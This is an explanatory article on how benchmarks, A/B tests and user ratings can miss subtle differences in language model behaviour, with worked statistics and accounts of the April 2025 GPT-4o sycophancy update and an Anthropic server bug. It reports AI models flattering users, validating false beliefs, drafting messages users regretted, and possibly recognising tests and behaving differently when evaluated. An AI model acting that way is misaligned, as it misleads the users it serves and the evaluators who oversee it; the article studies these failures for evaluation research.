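# Can benchmarks capture differences in AI model behaviour that people do not notice?

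## How model behaviour is compared, and what it means for a difference to be undetectable

A large language model is a program that writes text in response to a prompt. Companies often revise their models by training them further, rewriting the standing instructions that precede every conversation, or storing the model's numbers at lower precision to save money. These changes can unintentionally alter a model's tone, caution, honesty or other habits. Researchers and developers therefore compare versions of a model, and models from rival companies, by using tests with fixed questions, collecting user ratings and reading the outputs. Whether the tests can detect differences that readers miss depends on what a model's behaviour consists of and what it means for someone not to notice a difference.

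### A model as a distribution over responses

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The software usually draws a token at random according to those probabilities, appends it and repeats, so the same prompt can lead to many different responses. A full description of the model's behaviour on a prompt $x$ is therefore a probability distribution $P(y \mid x)$ over all possible responses $y$. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, use these distributions to compare two models on prompts drawn from some distribution $\pi$. If one model responds according to $P$ and the other according to $Q$, they behave identically on those prompts if and only if $P = Q$.

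By that standard almost any change to a model makes a difference, including changes that nobody could put into words. A behaviour difference, in the sense needed here, is narrower. Choose a kind of response, such as an apology or a refusal, and a kind of prompt. Each model then has a rate:

$$p = \Pr_{x \sim \pi,\; y \sim P(\cdot \mid x)}[\,y \text{ shows the behaviour}\,]$$

Two models differ in a behaviour when they show it at different rates. The rate depends on both the model and the prompts, so changing the prompts can change the rate or make the difference between the models disappear.

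A single response is weak evidence of how often a model behaves in a certain way. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, sampled the same prompts repeatedly and found that many have a small chance of producing a given behaviour. Even a prompt that the model nearly always refuses sometimes yields the forbidden instructions. Parikh (2026), in *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases*, asked 44 models to pick a word, four times each. "Serendipity" made up 41% of all answers, and 27 models gave it at least once. Someone who asked one model once and got "serendipity" would have had no reason to find it odd.

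### The tools of comparison

The most common tool for comparing models is the benchmark, a fixed set of prompts and a rule for scoring each model's answers. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks in *Measuring what Matters*. They treat each one as a task and a metric that together stand in for some wider ability. In GSM8K, for instance, the task is a set of grade-school word problems, the metric is an exact match with the right answer, and the ability is multi-step mathematical reasoning. Exact matching was at least part of the metric in 81.3% of the benchmarks they reviewed.

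It does not work for questions such as whether a response flatters the user, so evaluators often use an LLM judge for those, a language model that scores or labels other models' responses. Judges are cheap and can process many responses, but they make mistakes, and Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs many benchmarks, warns that the choice of judge can shift a score considerably. Parikh compared the judges' labels with a human coder's using Cohen's kappa, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. For the behaviours behind the main findings, the values ranged from 0.80 to 0.87, with one exception at 0.54.

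A company with a live product can also run an A/B test. It randomly assigns users to one of two versions and compares an aggregate user metric, a number averaged over many users, such as the share of thumbs-up ratings. Because assignment is random, a gap too large to be chance must come from the versions. The metric does not show which behaviour caused the gap, or whether several behaviours had opposing effects on it.

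People who read the outputs can describe a difference in words. Suppose someone reads 20 pairs of responses and notices that the second model apologises more. This is a hypothesis, a plain-language statement precise enough to test, but the pattern may be due to chance in those 20 pairs. Testing it requires held-out data, meaning prompts and responses that the reader set aside while forming the hypothesis. Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026), in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, split the data by prompt so that near-identical responses to the same prompt cannot appear in both sets. They then show a judge one held-out response at a time, without revealing which model wrote it, and ask the judge to score from 0 to 100 how well it fits the description of either model.

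Researchers often summarize such scores with the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen response from one model scores above a randomly chosen response from the other. An AUC of 0.5 means the scores distinguish the models no better than chance, and an AUC of 1 means they separate them perfectly. When researchers test many hypotheses at once, they must limit the false discovery rate, the expected share of reported findings that are false.

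A statistical test can find a difference where none exists or miss one that does. The significance level is the rate of false alarms the analyst will tolerate, and power is the probability of detecting a real difference. In *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research*, Naqvi, Divvi and colleagues (2026) give the usual settings as 5% for significance and 80% for power. They trace the 80% figure to the statistician Jacob Cohen, who judged a false alarm to be about four times as serious as a miss. Some tests, such as kernel tests, compare two bodies of text directly, without first specifying a behaviour to measure.

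### Five meanings of "humans cannot detect it"

The claim that people cannot detect a difference can describe at least five situations, and whether a benchmark can capture the difference depends on which one applies.

1. The difference shows only in rates over many responses. Parikh asked 45 models to choose between two defensible options, such as names for a cat, and then added "right?" to the question. Depending on the model, the tag moved the rate of agreement by anything from 32 percentage points up to 32 points down. A single "yes" reveals nothing of this. A benchmark can capture such a difference if it scores the behaviour and gathers enough responses.

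2. The difference is visible in individual responses, but nobody looked. Parikh also had coding agents follow a user's instruction that the project's own documentation contradicted. In six replies each, Anthropic's Claude Code never went along without mentioning the contradiction, and OpenAI's Codex did so every time. Anyone who laid the replies side by side could see it. A benchmark captures a difference of this kind only once somebody has thought of it and written it into the scoring rule.

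3. The behaviour is rare, or confined to certain prompts. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, start from the fact that $N$ independent samples contain $Np$ expected cases of a behaviour with probability $p$. If $p$ is one in 10,000, a test with 1,000 responses will probably contain no case, while ten million conversations will contain about a thousand. Jones and colleagues put typical evaluation sets at hundreds to thousands of prompts, against billions a day for deployed models. More prompts help, and so do prompts closer to real use, but there is no cheap way round the arithmetic yet. *PosteriorBench* (2026) compared methods for drawing out a model's own rare responses and found none that was both efficient and faithful to the way the model produces them.

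4. The difference lies in statistical patterns of the text that carry no meaning for a reader. A provider may watermark its output by nudging the choice of words according to a hidden rule, so that software can later recognise the text. The result can read like any other prose. Gao and colleagues point out that a comparison resting only on whether answers pass an automatic check can register no difference even where $P \neq Q$. An ordinary benchmark is therefore the wrong tool, though a statistical test on the text itself may succeed.

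5. The difference does not appear in the sampled outputs at all. Here, unlike in meaning 3, more sampling under the same conditions is no help. A model might recognise a test and behave differently in it, and Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, a study from OpenAI, describe most pre-release evaluations as recognisable. A duller cause is the sampling setting. Auditors often have the software take the most probable token at every step, which, as Gao and colleagues note, checks only that the models' top choices agree. Two models could then give identical test outputs while ordinary users, whose software samples at random, receive different text. No scoring rule can separate identical outputs. The evaluator has to change the conditions or examine the model's internals.

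These meanings can overlap. A behaviour may be both rare and one that nobody looked for, and then detecting it requires both a larger sample and a test that looks for it.

### A worked example: 5% against 7%

Meaning 1 is the easiest to put into numbers. Suppose that 5% of one model's responses contain an uncalled-for compliment, and 7% of another's do. Over a million responses from each, the second model pays 20,000 more compliments. A reader who goes through 20 responses from each will find, on average, 1.0 case from the first model and 1.4 from the second, a gap smaller than the chance variation in the counts. Under the binomial distribution, the second model has the higher count in about 46% of such readings, the two tie in 27%, and the first has the higher count in 26%. The reader is therefore more likely than not to see no difference or the wrong one.

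For a proper test, Naqvi and colleagues give the standard formula for the number of responses needed from each model:

$$n = \frac{(z_{1-\alpha/2} + z_{1-\beta})^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

Here $\alpha$ is the significance level and $1-\beta$ the power. At 5% and 80%, the two $z$ values, which come from the normal curve, are 1.960 and 0.842. Putting in the two rates gives

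$$n = \frac{(1.960 + 0.842)^2 \times (0.0475 + 0.0651)}{0.02^2} \approx 2{,}210$$

or about 2,200 responses per model. The gap enters as a square, so small gaps are expensive: telling 5% from 6% takes more than 8,000 responses per model. Rarity costs more still. If both rates were a hundred times lower, 0.05% and 0.07%, the same formula would call for about 235,000.

The calculation assumes that responses are independent and labels are correct. If an LLM judge missed a fifth of the compliments and wrongly flagged 2% of the responses without one, it would report rates of 5.9% and 7.5% instead. The narrower gap would raise the required sample size to about 4,000.

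Even with perfect labels, no one could reliably tell which model wrote a particular response. With a yes-or-no label, the AUC is 0.5 plus half the gap between the two models' rates, which here comes to 0.51, where 0.5 is chance. A difference between models can therefore be well established but almost useless for guessing which one wrote a single response.

### What small question sets do to small differences

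Many benchmarks have far fewer than 2,200 questions. GPQA has 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, which experts wrote to be hard to answer with a web search. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) explains that GPQA-Diamond, a widely used subset, keeps the 198 questions that both expert checkers answered correctly and most non-experts got wrong. If a benchmark of that size tested for compliments instead of scientific knowledge, with one response to each prompt, it would have a power of about 13% to detect a difference between rates of 5% and 7%. It would therefore miss the difference roughly seven times in eight.

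Benchmarks can also miss small differences in accuracy. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) calculates the smallest gap between two models that a benchmark can detect at the usual statistical settings. With 198 questions, that gap was 13.2 percentage points for one answer per question and 7.5 for ten. Extra answers average out the randomness in the model's responses, but not the chance involved in which questions the benchmark contains. Detecting a 3-point gap took about 970 questions, even with no randomness in the answers, and Miller recommends that new benchmarks contain at least 1,000. These figures rest on assumed variances, so real data would change them somewhat.

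Epoch AI ran one model on GPQA-Diamond with several prompt wordings and sampling settings, and the average scores ranged from 74% to 80%. That spread was not statistically significant on a benchmark of 198 questions.

How much the choice of questions adds to the uncertainty in a benchmark score depends on what the score is used for. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a report from the US standards agency, distinguishes accuracy on a benchmark's fixed questions from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. Estimates for the wider population have larger error bars, so some pairs of models may differ significantly on the fixed questions in GPQA-Diamond but not on similar questions in general. Anyone who wants to know how a model will behave with its users needs the estimate for the wider population.

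Other well-known benchmarks are no larger, or only slightly larger. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) lists 15 problems for the mathematics competition AIME, 75 for MLE-bench, about 300 for FrontierMath and 500 for SWE-bench Verified. It also shows that the usual formula makes error bars too narrow on small sets of questions. In simulations with 100 questions, intervals that should have contained the true value 95% of the time did so 92.5% of the time. If a model gets every question right, the formula gives an error bar of zero width, however few questions there are.

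Evaluators sometimes shrink large benchmarks to save money, which makes the scores noisier again. Yauney, Warraich and Swayamdipta (2025) studied this in *How Reliable is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?*, using pairs of models that scored 2 points apart on the full MMLU-Pro, a general-knowledge benchmark of about 12,000 questions. With 10 questions, no method of choosing them ranked such a pair correctly more than 65% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. With 500 questions, many methods, including random selection, were correct more than 90% of the time.

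Published scores often omit this uncertainty. Of the 445 benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed, only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. *evalci* (2026), which introduces a software package for such tests, re-analysed one public comparison of many models and found that a third of the gaps between neighbouring ranks were not statistically significant.

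## The argument that benchmarks and user ratings miss what nobody looked for

Collecting more responses solves the problem of small samples if the benchmark scores the behaviour in question. Two other objections to current evaluation are harder to meet with more data. The first is that benchmarks miss whatever their designers did not think of. The second is that user ratings mostly reflect how an answer feels at the time, and averaging them over many people hides serious problems that affect only a few.

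### The designer's-notice argument

The objection to benchmarks runs as follows:

1. A benchmark needs a scoring rule, since without one it is only a list of prompts.
2. A scoring rule needs an idea of what to score, such as correct answers, refusals or compliments.
3. The idea comes from something that a person has noticed in a model or imagined that a model might do.
4. Differences that nobody has noticed or imagined therefore go unmeasured.

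Holtzman, West and Zettlemoyer (2023), in *Generative Models as a Complex Systems Science*, defend a version of this argument with a thought experiment in which a laboratory releases the "Newformer", a model with an entirely new design that beats its predecessors on most benchmarks. The scores show that the model is better at the tasks people wanted done, and very little else. If it did unexpectedly badly on one of two similar benchmarks, the gap would suggest a new behaviour and help researchers decide where to look. But they think the gap could not identify a behaviour that nobody had yet observed.

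Their historical example is prompting. Users of GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, could get a summary of an article by typing "TL;DR" after it, and a translation by laying out the text in the right pattern. Researchers learned this by inspecting what the model wrote. Training it further on benchmark tasks and recording its scores would not have revealed these techniques. Nobody tested them on benchmarks until researchers had noticed them.

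Even when designers know what they want to measure, their benchmark can measure something else. Holtzman and colleagues cite SNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, which some systems could solve without reading both sentences. Image-captioning systems sometimes mentioned objects that were not in the picture, and the standard metrics gave these captions higher scores because their wording was closer to that of the reference captions.

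In mathematical terms, let $f(x,y)$ be the number that a scoring rule assigns to response $y$ on prompt $x$, for example 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. A benchmark score estimates the average of $f$ over a model's responses:

$$S_f(P) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \pi,\; y \sim P(\cdot \mid x)}\,[\,f(x,y)\,]$$

If $S_f(P) = S_f(Q)$, the two models look identical on the benchmark, however else they differ. They may even differ in the quality that $f$ measures. For example, if two models each answer 70 of 100 questions correctly and fail none of the same questions, one is right and the other wrong on 60 of them.

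Adding benchmarks does not remove the problem. For a single prompt with $n$ possible responses, a model's behaviour is a list of $n$ probabilities that add up to 1. Each benchmark score adds one linear equation that the probabilities must satisfy, so $k$ scores give $k+1$ equations in $n$ unknowns. As long as $n$ is larger than $k+1$ and the model gives every response some probability, infinitely many other lists produce the same scores. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, $n$ is $10^{25}$ for five-token responses alone. This proves only that some difference can always go undetected, and most such differences would be trivial, such as a slight preference for one synonym over another.

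Some of the differences that benchmarks miss are not trivial. *BehaviorBox* (2025) compared language models that had almost the same perplexity, a standard measure of how badly a model predicts a body of text. The models still differed in how well they predicted particular kinds of formatting and particular sentence constructions in specific contexts. An analyst could have found such gaps by averaging within categories of text, but would first have had to know which categories mattered.

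Holtzman and colleagues would rather have researchers look for behaviours, which they define as rules that predict some feature of a model's output from the prompt. They measure the value of a rule $B$ by mutual information, the amount by which knowing the rule's prediction reduces uncertainty about the output:

$$I(Y; B(X)) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid B(X))$$

Here $X$ is the prompt, $Y$ is the model's output and $H$ is the uncertainty in bits. A good rule is short and removes many bits of uncertainty about the output. The rule "The model copies unusual names from the article into its summary" removes some, but an overall benchmark score removes none because it is the same for every prompt.

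### How a benchmark can register what nobody predicted

The step from "nobody imagined it" to "nothing measured it" is too quick. A behaviour that the designer never considered may still affect whatever the benchmark does score. Suppose one model shows the behaviour at rate $p$ and the other at rate $p + \delta$, and that in both models responses with the behaviour score $\mu_1$ on average and responses without it score $\mu_0$. Then

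$$S_f(Q) - S_f(P) = \delta\,(\mu_1 - \mu_0)$$

The score changes whenever both factors are nonzero. Suppose a judge gives flattering responses 10 extra points out of 100. If compliments rise from 5% of responses to 7%, the score rises by 0.2 points, which evaluators would attribute to chance. If they rise to 60%, the score rises by 5.5 points. A broad suite of benchmarks is more likely to detect the new behaviour, since at least one of its scoring rules may be sensitive to it.

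Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024) deliberately produced a reaction of this kind in *Dissecting Human and LLM Preferences*. They used AlpacaEval 2.0, in which an LLM judge compares a model's responses to 805 user requests with earlier responses from OpenAI's GPT-4-Turbo. They tested GPT-4-Turbo itself, instructing it to write in the ways that the judge favoured most. With the weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo as judge, this raised its win rate from 50% to 82%. With GPT-4-Turbo as judge, it raised the win rate by less than one percentage point, although instructions to write in the ways that this judge favoured least cut it to 22%. The underlying model was the same throughout, but someone who saw only the jump to 82% could have concluded that its answers had become much more useful.

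Prompts can also reveal behaviour they were not written to test. Pope and colleagues told a model to adopt one of 36 personas and compared it with the same model without the instruction, using prompts written to test the other 35. On average, 65% of these unrelated sets of prompts led to a correct description of the adopted persona, and in every run at least one did. A language model wrote the descriptions after reading free-form answers from both versions. Many persona tests, however, keep only a "yes" or "no", and so discard any difference in how the two models explain or qualify the same answer. An old benchmark's prompts may therefore be worth running again even when its scoring rule would reveal nothing new.

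These reactions were easy to see partly because the instructions were meant to change nearly every response, which puts $\delta$ close to 1. An accidental side effect that affects one response in fifty would be harder to see.

Software can supply the idea of what to look for, although the designer's-notice argument also assumes that a person must. In *What's in My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) studied which features of an answer win votes, and argued that a list drawn up in advance would limit what they could find. They took pairs of answers to the same prompt and turned each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning. They then trained a sparse autoencoder on the difference between the two lists in each pair. This tool breaks the differences into features that each ideally stand for one recognisable pattern. It learned 32 features per dataset, of which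 about four applied to any given pair. A language model wrote a description of each feature, such as "uses emojis", from five strong examples. The researchers kept a description only if another language model, given nothing but that description, could pick out the feature in new pairs better than chance.

A designer could build a benchmark around any description that passes the check. The check matters because language models also propose behaviours that are not there. In *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control*, Madras, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that between 40% and 95% of the patterns several such methods reported were false when nothing controlled the error rate.

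The argument still supports a weaker conclusion than the original one. A benchmark score may indicate a difference nobody imagined, usually a large one, but it will not identify the cause. A person or program still has to compare the outputs. Once a behaviour has a name, evaluators can combine it with tasks that already have tests. Holtzman and colleagues give the example of a model that can hide a secret word in its text. Evaluators could then test this ability in poems, computer code and anything else the model writes.

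That process may have no natural end. In *Evaluation blind spots and eliciting moving targets*, Jessica Hullman compares it to whack-a-mole because each new kind of feedback in training can disturb the whole model, so evaluators would have to re-evaluate everything. She also doubts that the targets stay fixed, since people's ideas of appropriate behaviour change as they find new uses for the models.

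### What users reward

An average user rating can hide differences just as a benchmark score can, because it is also a score, with $f$ equal to 1 for a thumbs-up and 0 for a thumbs-down. Ratings do have one advantage, which is that users can react to anything they dislike, so a company running an A/B test need not decide in advance which behaviours matter. But critics add that this $f$ measures surface phenomena. They argue that users reward a pleasant tone and agreement with their own views, that the average conceals groups who fare badly, and that people rate the answer in front of them rather than its effects months later.

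Much of the public evidence on the first point comes from Chatbot Arena, also called LMArena or Arena, a website where visitors ask two anonymous models a question and vote for the better answer. Li, Zhou and colleagues took about 5,200 of these votes and had GPT-4-Turbo rate the answers on properties such as politeness, humour and the number of errors. They then estimated how often an answer would win if it was better than the other on one property and equal on the rest.

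| The answer has fewer ... | Chance that people prefer it | Chance that GPT-4-Turbo prefers it |
|---|---|---|
| severe errors | 63% | 76% |
| moderate errors | 52% | 58% |
| minor errors | 49% | 50% |

Severe errors affected people's preferences, though less than they affected the model's, and other errors had almost no effect. People disliked answers that admitted the model's limits. When their question expressed an opinion, they favoured answers that supported it, and they showed little preference for answers that corrected a mistake in the question. As the designer's-notice argument would lead us to expect, the study could not detect preferences for anything beyond the 29 properties the researchers chose.

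*Style Over Substance* (2025) reports a similar bias, in which factually wrong answers were rated above answers that were too short or contained grammatical errors. The paper's remedy, rating accuracy and other qualities separately, made LLM judges noticeably better, especially on factual accuracy, but did not significantly improve crowd workers' ratings. Asking people a more precise question may not help if they do not check the facts.

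Arena's own staff have tried to separate style from content. The site ranks models with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each one a strength and treats the chance of winning a vote as a function of the difference between two strengths. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, added terms for style:

$$\Pr(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma\big(\beta_A - \beta_B + \gamma \cdot z\big)$$

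Here $\beta_A$ and $\beta_B$ are the strengths, $\sigma$ is the function that turns any number into a probability, and $z$ measures how the two answers differ in length and in their use of headings, lists and bold type. The weights $\gamma$ separate the effect of style from the strengths. With this adjustment, two small models, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini, fell below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama-3.1-405B rose substantially.

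Length mattered most when LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* added emojis and emotional tone to the model. It had a weight of 0.238, and no other feature exceeded 0.043 in either direction. Tone appears to matter more in Arena's raw votes, where very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time, but that figure includes any advantage that cheerful answers have in length, formatting or quality. The adjusted figures are also uncertain, because some answers are longer for a good reason, such as because they include the working. Only an experiment that varied style at random could establish how much of the effect is superficial. Other leaderboards make similar adjustments. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) describes corrections for length, formatting and how long an answer took to load.

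Movva and colleagues derived their features from the data and found much the same preference for presentation. On Arena, headings, lists and bold type raised an answer's chance of winning by 19 percentage points at equal length, and refusing the request lowered it by 31. The refusals often concerned toxic requests that the rival answer fulfilled. When the researchers reversed the votes in such cases and recalculated the ranking, 16 of 30 models moved by at least 50 points on Arena's scale, where a 50-point lead means winning about 57% of votes. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112 points. A single behaviour had therefore shifted the overall scores considerably, and no one could have known this from the ranking alone.

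Users reward more than polish and flattery. In one of the seven datasets that Movva and colleagues studied, a direct and relevant answer raised the chance of winning by 36 points. Reddit users preferred answers that took a critical stance and stressed bad consequences, so they were not simply rewarding agreement. The researchers had also removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics, where accuracy would have counted for more. What people reward depends on who they are and what they are asking. "Surface phenomena" describes a tendency in the ratings, and a strong one on Arena, but it leaves out much of what affects them.

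### Small groups inside a large average

The second charge against aggregate metrics is mostly a matter of arithmetic. Suppose an update damages a model's answers to 1% of requests, say those about one kind of legal document, and that approval of those answers falls from 60% to 30%. The other 99% of answers stay at 60%. Overall approval becomes

$$0.99 \times 60\% + 0.01 \times 30\% = 59.7\%$$

a fall of 0.3 points. At the usual settings, the sample-size formula used earlier for compliments gives

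$$n = \frac{(1.960 + 0.842)^2 \times (0.2400 + 0.2406)}{0.003^2} \approx 420{,}000$$

rated responses in each arm of the A/B test. If users rate one response in a hundred, each arm needs 42 million responses. And a small improvement elsewhere could hide the damage completely. If a friendlier tone raised approval of the unaffected answers from 60% to 60.3%, the overall figure would return to 60%, and no sample size would reveal that anything had gone wrong.

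An analyst who knew which requests were affected would need far fewer ratings. Detecting a fall from 60% to 30% among those requests takes about 40 rated responses per arm, which means collecting roughly 4,000 ratings across all requests. More generally, if a share $s$ of requests is affected, detecting the change in the overall average takes a total sample proportional to $1/s^2$, whereas testing within the affected group takes one proportional to $1/s$.

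The analyst does not need to know the right group in advance. The company could divide its traffic into 100 equal categories and test each one, tightening the significance level a hundredfold to allow for the extra tests. The requirement would rise to about 94 ratings per category in each arm, or 9,400 overall, still about one forty-fifth of 420,000. This works only if the damaged answers are concentrated in particular categories. If they are spread evenly over all 100, each category shows the same fall of 0.3 points, and dividing the data makes the fall harder to detect. Segmented metrics therefore depend on how someone chooses to divide the traffic, much as a benchmark depends on what someone chooses to score.

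Averages also hide differences in taste. In *Personalized Benchmarking*, Gârbacea, Wang and Tan (2026) ranked 20 models separately for each of the 115 Chatbot Arena users who had cast at least 25 votes, then compared these personal rankings with the global one. With Elo ratings, the average rank correlation was 0.43, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. With the Bradley–Terry model, it was 0.04, and 57% of users had a correlation below 0.1. The paper concludes that global rankings mislead most users.

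Each user cast too few votes to support that. The average user submitted 59 different queries, so each of the 20 models appeared about six times per user, and a win rate based on six votes has a standard error of around 20 percentage points. If the models' true win rates have a standard deviation of 15 points, a user who agreed perfectly with the global ranking would still show a correlation of only about 0.6. Against that baseline, 0.43 suggests modest disagreement. The 0.04 figure comes from the same votes, and the Bradley–Terry method is unreliable with so few, since it assigns unlimited strength to any model that happens to win every time. Gârbacea and colleagues did find that a user's topics and writing style helped to predict the personal ranking, cutting the error by 35% for Elo ratings, which suggests that some of the disagreement is real, though they checked this on only 18 users.

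Movva and colleagues have better evidence, because they pooled many people's votes to study one feature at a time. In a dataset that records who cast each vote, people on average strongly preferred bulleted lists to paragraphs, but an estimated 18% preferred paragraphs. A company that switched to bullet points because of this average would raise its approval rate by pleasing most of its users, while annoying nearly a fifth of them.

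### Approval now and effects later

Ratings also tend to come from short interactions. According to LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data*, about 70% of votes are the first of a session. A habit that becomes tiresome or harmful only after weeks of use is unlikely to affect these ratings.

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, studied a case where short-term approval and long-term interest may conflict. They examined 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's assistant, for "disempowerment potential", meaning that a conversation could leave the user with distorted beliefs, or that the user hands moral judgements or important personal decisions over to the AI. In some conversations Claude confirmed elaborate theories of persecution, and in others it wrote romantic messages that users apparently sent word for word. Severe cases were rare. The most common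 kind, severe potential for distorted beliefs, occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations.

The researchers then examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated. Those with moderate or severe disempowerment potential received a higher share of thumbs-up than the average conversation, and this held for distorted beliefs, delegated judgements and delegated decisions. An increase in such conversations would therefore probably raise the overall approval rate, if it changed it at all, so a company that watched only that rate would see no reason to investigate.

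The finding has limits. Conversations with the potential for harm may not have caused any, the software that classified the conversations made mistakes, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more cautious answer. People who rate conversations may also differ from those who do not. Still, if users had noticed and disliked these patterns, their ratings should have shown it.

Companies also use ratings to train preference models, which predict which answers people will like and are used to guide the assistant's training. Sharma and colleagues tested one that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. For each of 360 artificial prompts designed to invite disempowering answers, they generated up to 32 answers and picked the one the preference model scored highest. This did not substantially change the share of disempowering answers, so the preference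 model was less biased towards them than raw ratings would suggest, but it did not guard against them either.

### What fuller feedback can show

Companies collect more from users than an average rating. Long after an A/B test has ended, analysts can compare the two versions within any group they can define from information recorded before it began. Companies can also run longer tests and measure something other than approval. Sharma and colleagues cite two randomised trials of sustained AI use, neither of which found a discernible long-term benefit to users' psychological or social well-being. A few thumbs-up ratings could not have measured that. A long experiment still needs a well-chosen outcome, because an assistant that flatters users or makes them dependent may do very well if the company measures only whether people keep coming back.

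Written comments are the most informative of these sources, because a user can describe a problem that no analyst had thought of. Movva and colleagues took 5,000 explanations that people in one dataset had written for their votes, and checked them against the four or so features that their software had detected in each pair of answers. At least one feature matched the stated reason in 60% of cases, compared with 33% for features chosen at random from the rest. The explanations contain information about which behaviour prompted the vote, although they are brief and people are often wrong about their own motives.

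Sharma and colleagues found something similar in the conversations themselves. Some users came back to say that they regretted sending a message Claude had written, telling it "it wasn't me", for example. Conversations with signs that users had acted against their own values had much lower approval than average, so their low ratings matched what users said. Where users had adopted false beliefs, approval was above average, and most of these users expressed continued belief rather than regret, because they did not recognise a problem to complain about.

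Expert testers can complain in writing before a product is released. Hullman suggests that they may detect subtle shifts better than benchmarks or crowds do, although she questions how stable and informative their judgements are. Developers can also easily overrule them when all the metrics look good, as OpenAI did with its April 2025 update to GPT-4o, which some of its testers had thought was slightly off.

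## Three product incidents that evaluations missed

In three well-documented cases, a company made its assistant worse but saw no cause for alarm in its own evaluations. One was OpenAI's launch of the GPT-4o update despite its testers' doubts, and the other two happened at Anthropic. In each case, the company later published a detailed account of what its benchmarks, user metrics and staff had picked up. Most of the evidence therefore comes from the companies that made the mistakes.

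### GPT-4o, April 2025

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, which 500 million people were using each week. The update combined several changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial on its own. One of them added a reward signal, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, to reinforcement learning. In this stage of training, the model writes responses, reward signals rate them, and the model is adjusted to make highly rated responses more likely. OpenAI later concluded that the changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

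Before the launch, results on OpenAI's benchmarks for mathematics, coding, personality and general usefulness were mostly good. Its safety evaluations dealt largely with malicious users, so they were unlikely to catch a model that was too agreeable with ordinary ones. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, reports that OpenAI also A/B tested a handful of high-scoring candidates on some of its users. Users preferred the responses of one version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily.

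Only the expert testers had doubts, and accounts of those doubts differ. OpenAI says some of them thought the model "felt" slightly off, but their concern was with tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the team in charge of ChatGPT's tone found HH too eager to prolong conversations and to validate users in over-the-top language. Three employees told them the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. If this account is right, the testers had already identified the behaviour but had no measurement of it. OpenAI had no deployment evaluation for sycophancy, and it followed the favourable metrics despite the testers' doubts.

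Lambert (2025), in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, estimates that a release process like OpenAI's produces hundreds of signals. He argues that researchers, who spend their careers improving measurable scores, can easily come to believe that so many scores cover everything important. When a few colleagues feel uneasy, their concern is hard to defend against that much data.

OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and completed it on Friday. Users complained at once. One asked, as a joke, whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea and got the reply that it had potential. VentureBeat named Emmett Shear, who had briefly been OpenAI's chief executive, among those who raised concerns. On Sunday night the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede every conversation. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version of the model, which took about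 a day.

The public objected quickly to a model that had done well in an A/B test. Perhaps most people liked it and a vocal minority did not, in which case its average rating would still look good. The launch also let users compare thousands of conversations, which made it easier to see a difference in rates that is invisible in any one of them. For example, someone told that their idea is brilliant may take the compliment as sincere until they see screenshots of the same praise for other people's ideas.

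The version OpenAI restored in the rollback was also sycophantic. OpenAI chose GG, a version from late March, because going back further would have meant losing gains in mathematics, science and coding. Live Science's *'Annoying' version of ChatGPT pulled after chatbot wouldn't stop flattering users* quotes a post in which Sam Altman, the chief executive, had complained that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic, and according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries those updates included GG. In March, Altman and other leaders had already received puzzling emails from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. The public objected within days to the jump from GG to HH, but OpenAI had not withdrawn GG over its sycophancy. A test that only compared each version with the one before could also pass a series of small increases in sycophancy.

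In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. It later said it would treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a launch, even when A/B tests looked good, and take hands-on testing more seriously. It also planned an optional early-testing phase for users and began adding sycophancy evaluations to its release process.

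### Claude's servers, August and September 2025

In the summer of 2025, three overlapping bugs in the software that ran Anthropic's models changed the answers people received, according to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025). OpenAI had retrained its model, but in this case $P(y \mid x)$ changed even though the numbers that make up the model did not.

The longest-lasting incident was a routing error. From 5 August, Anthropic's software sent about 0.8% of requests for the model Sonnet 4 to servers intended for an upcoming version that could accept much longer texts, and these servers gave worse responses. On 29 August, a routine change to how the company distributed traffic sent many more requests to those servers. In the worst hour, on 31 August, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests were misrouted. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, during this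 period had at least one misrouted message.

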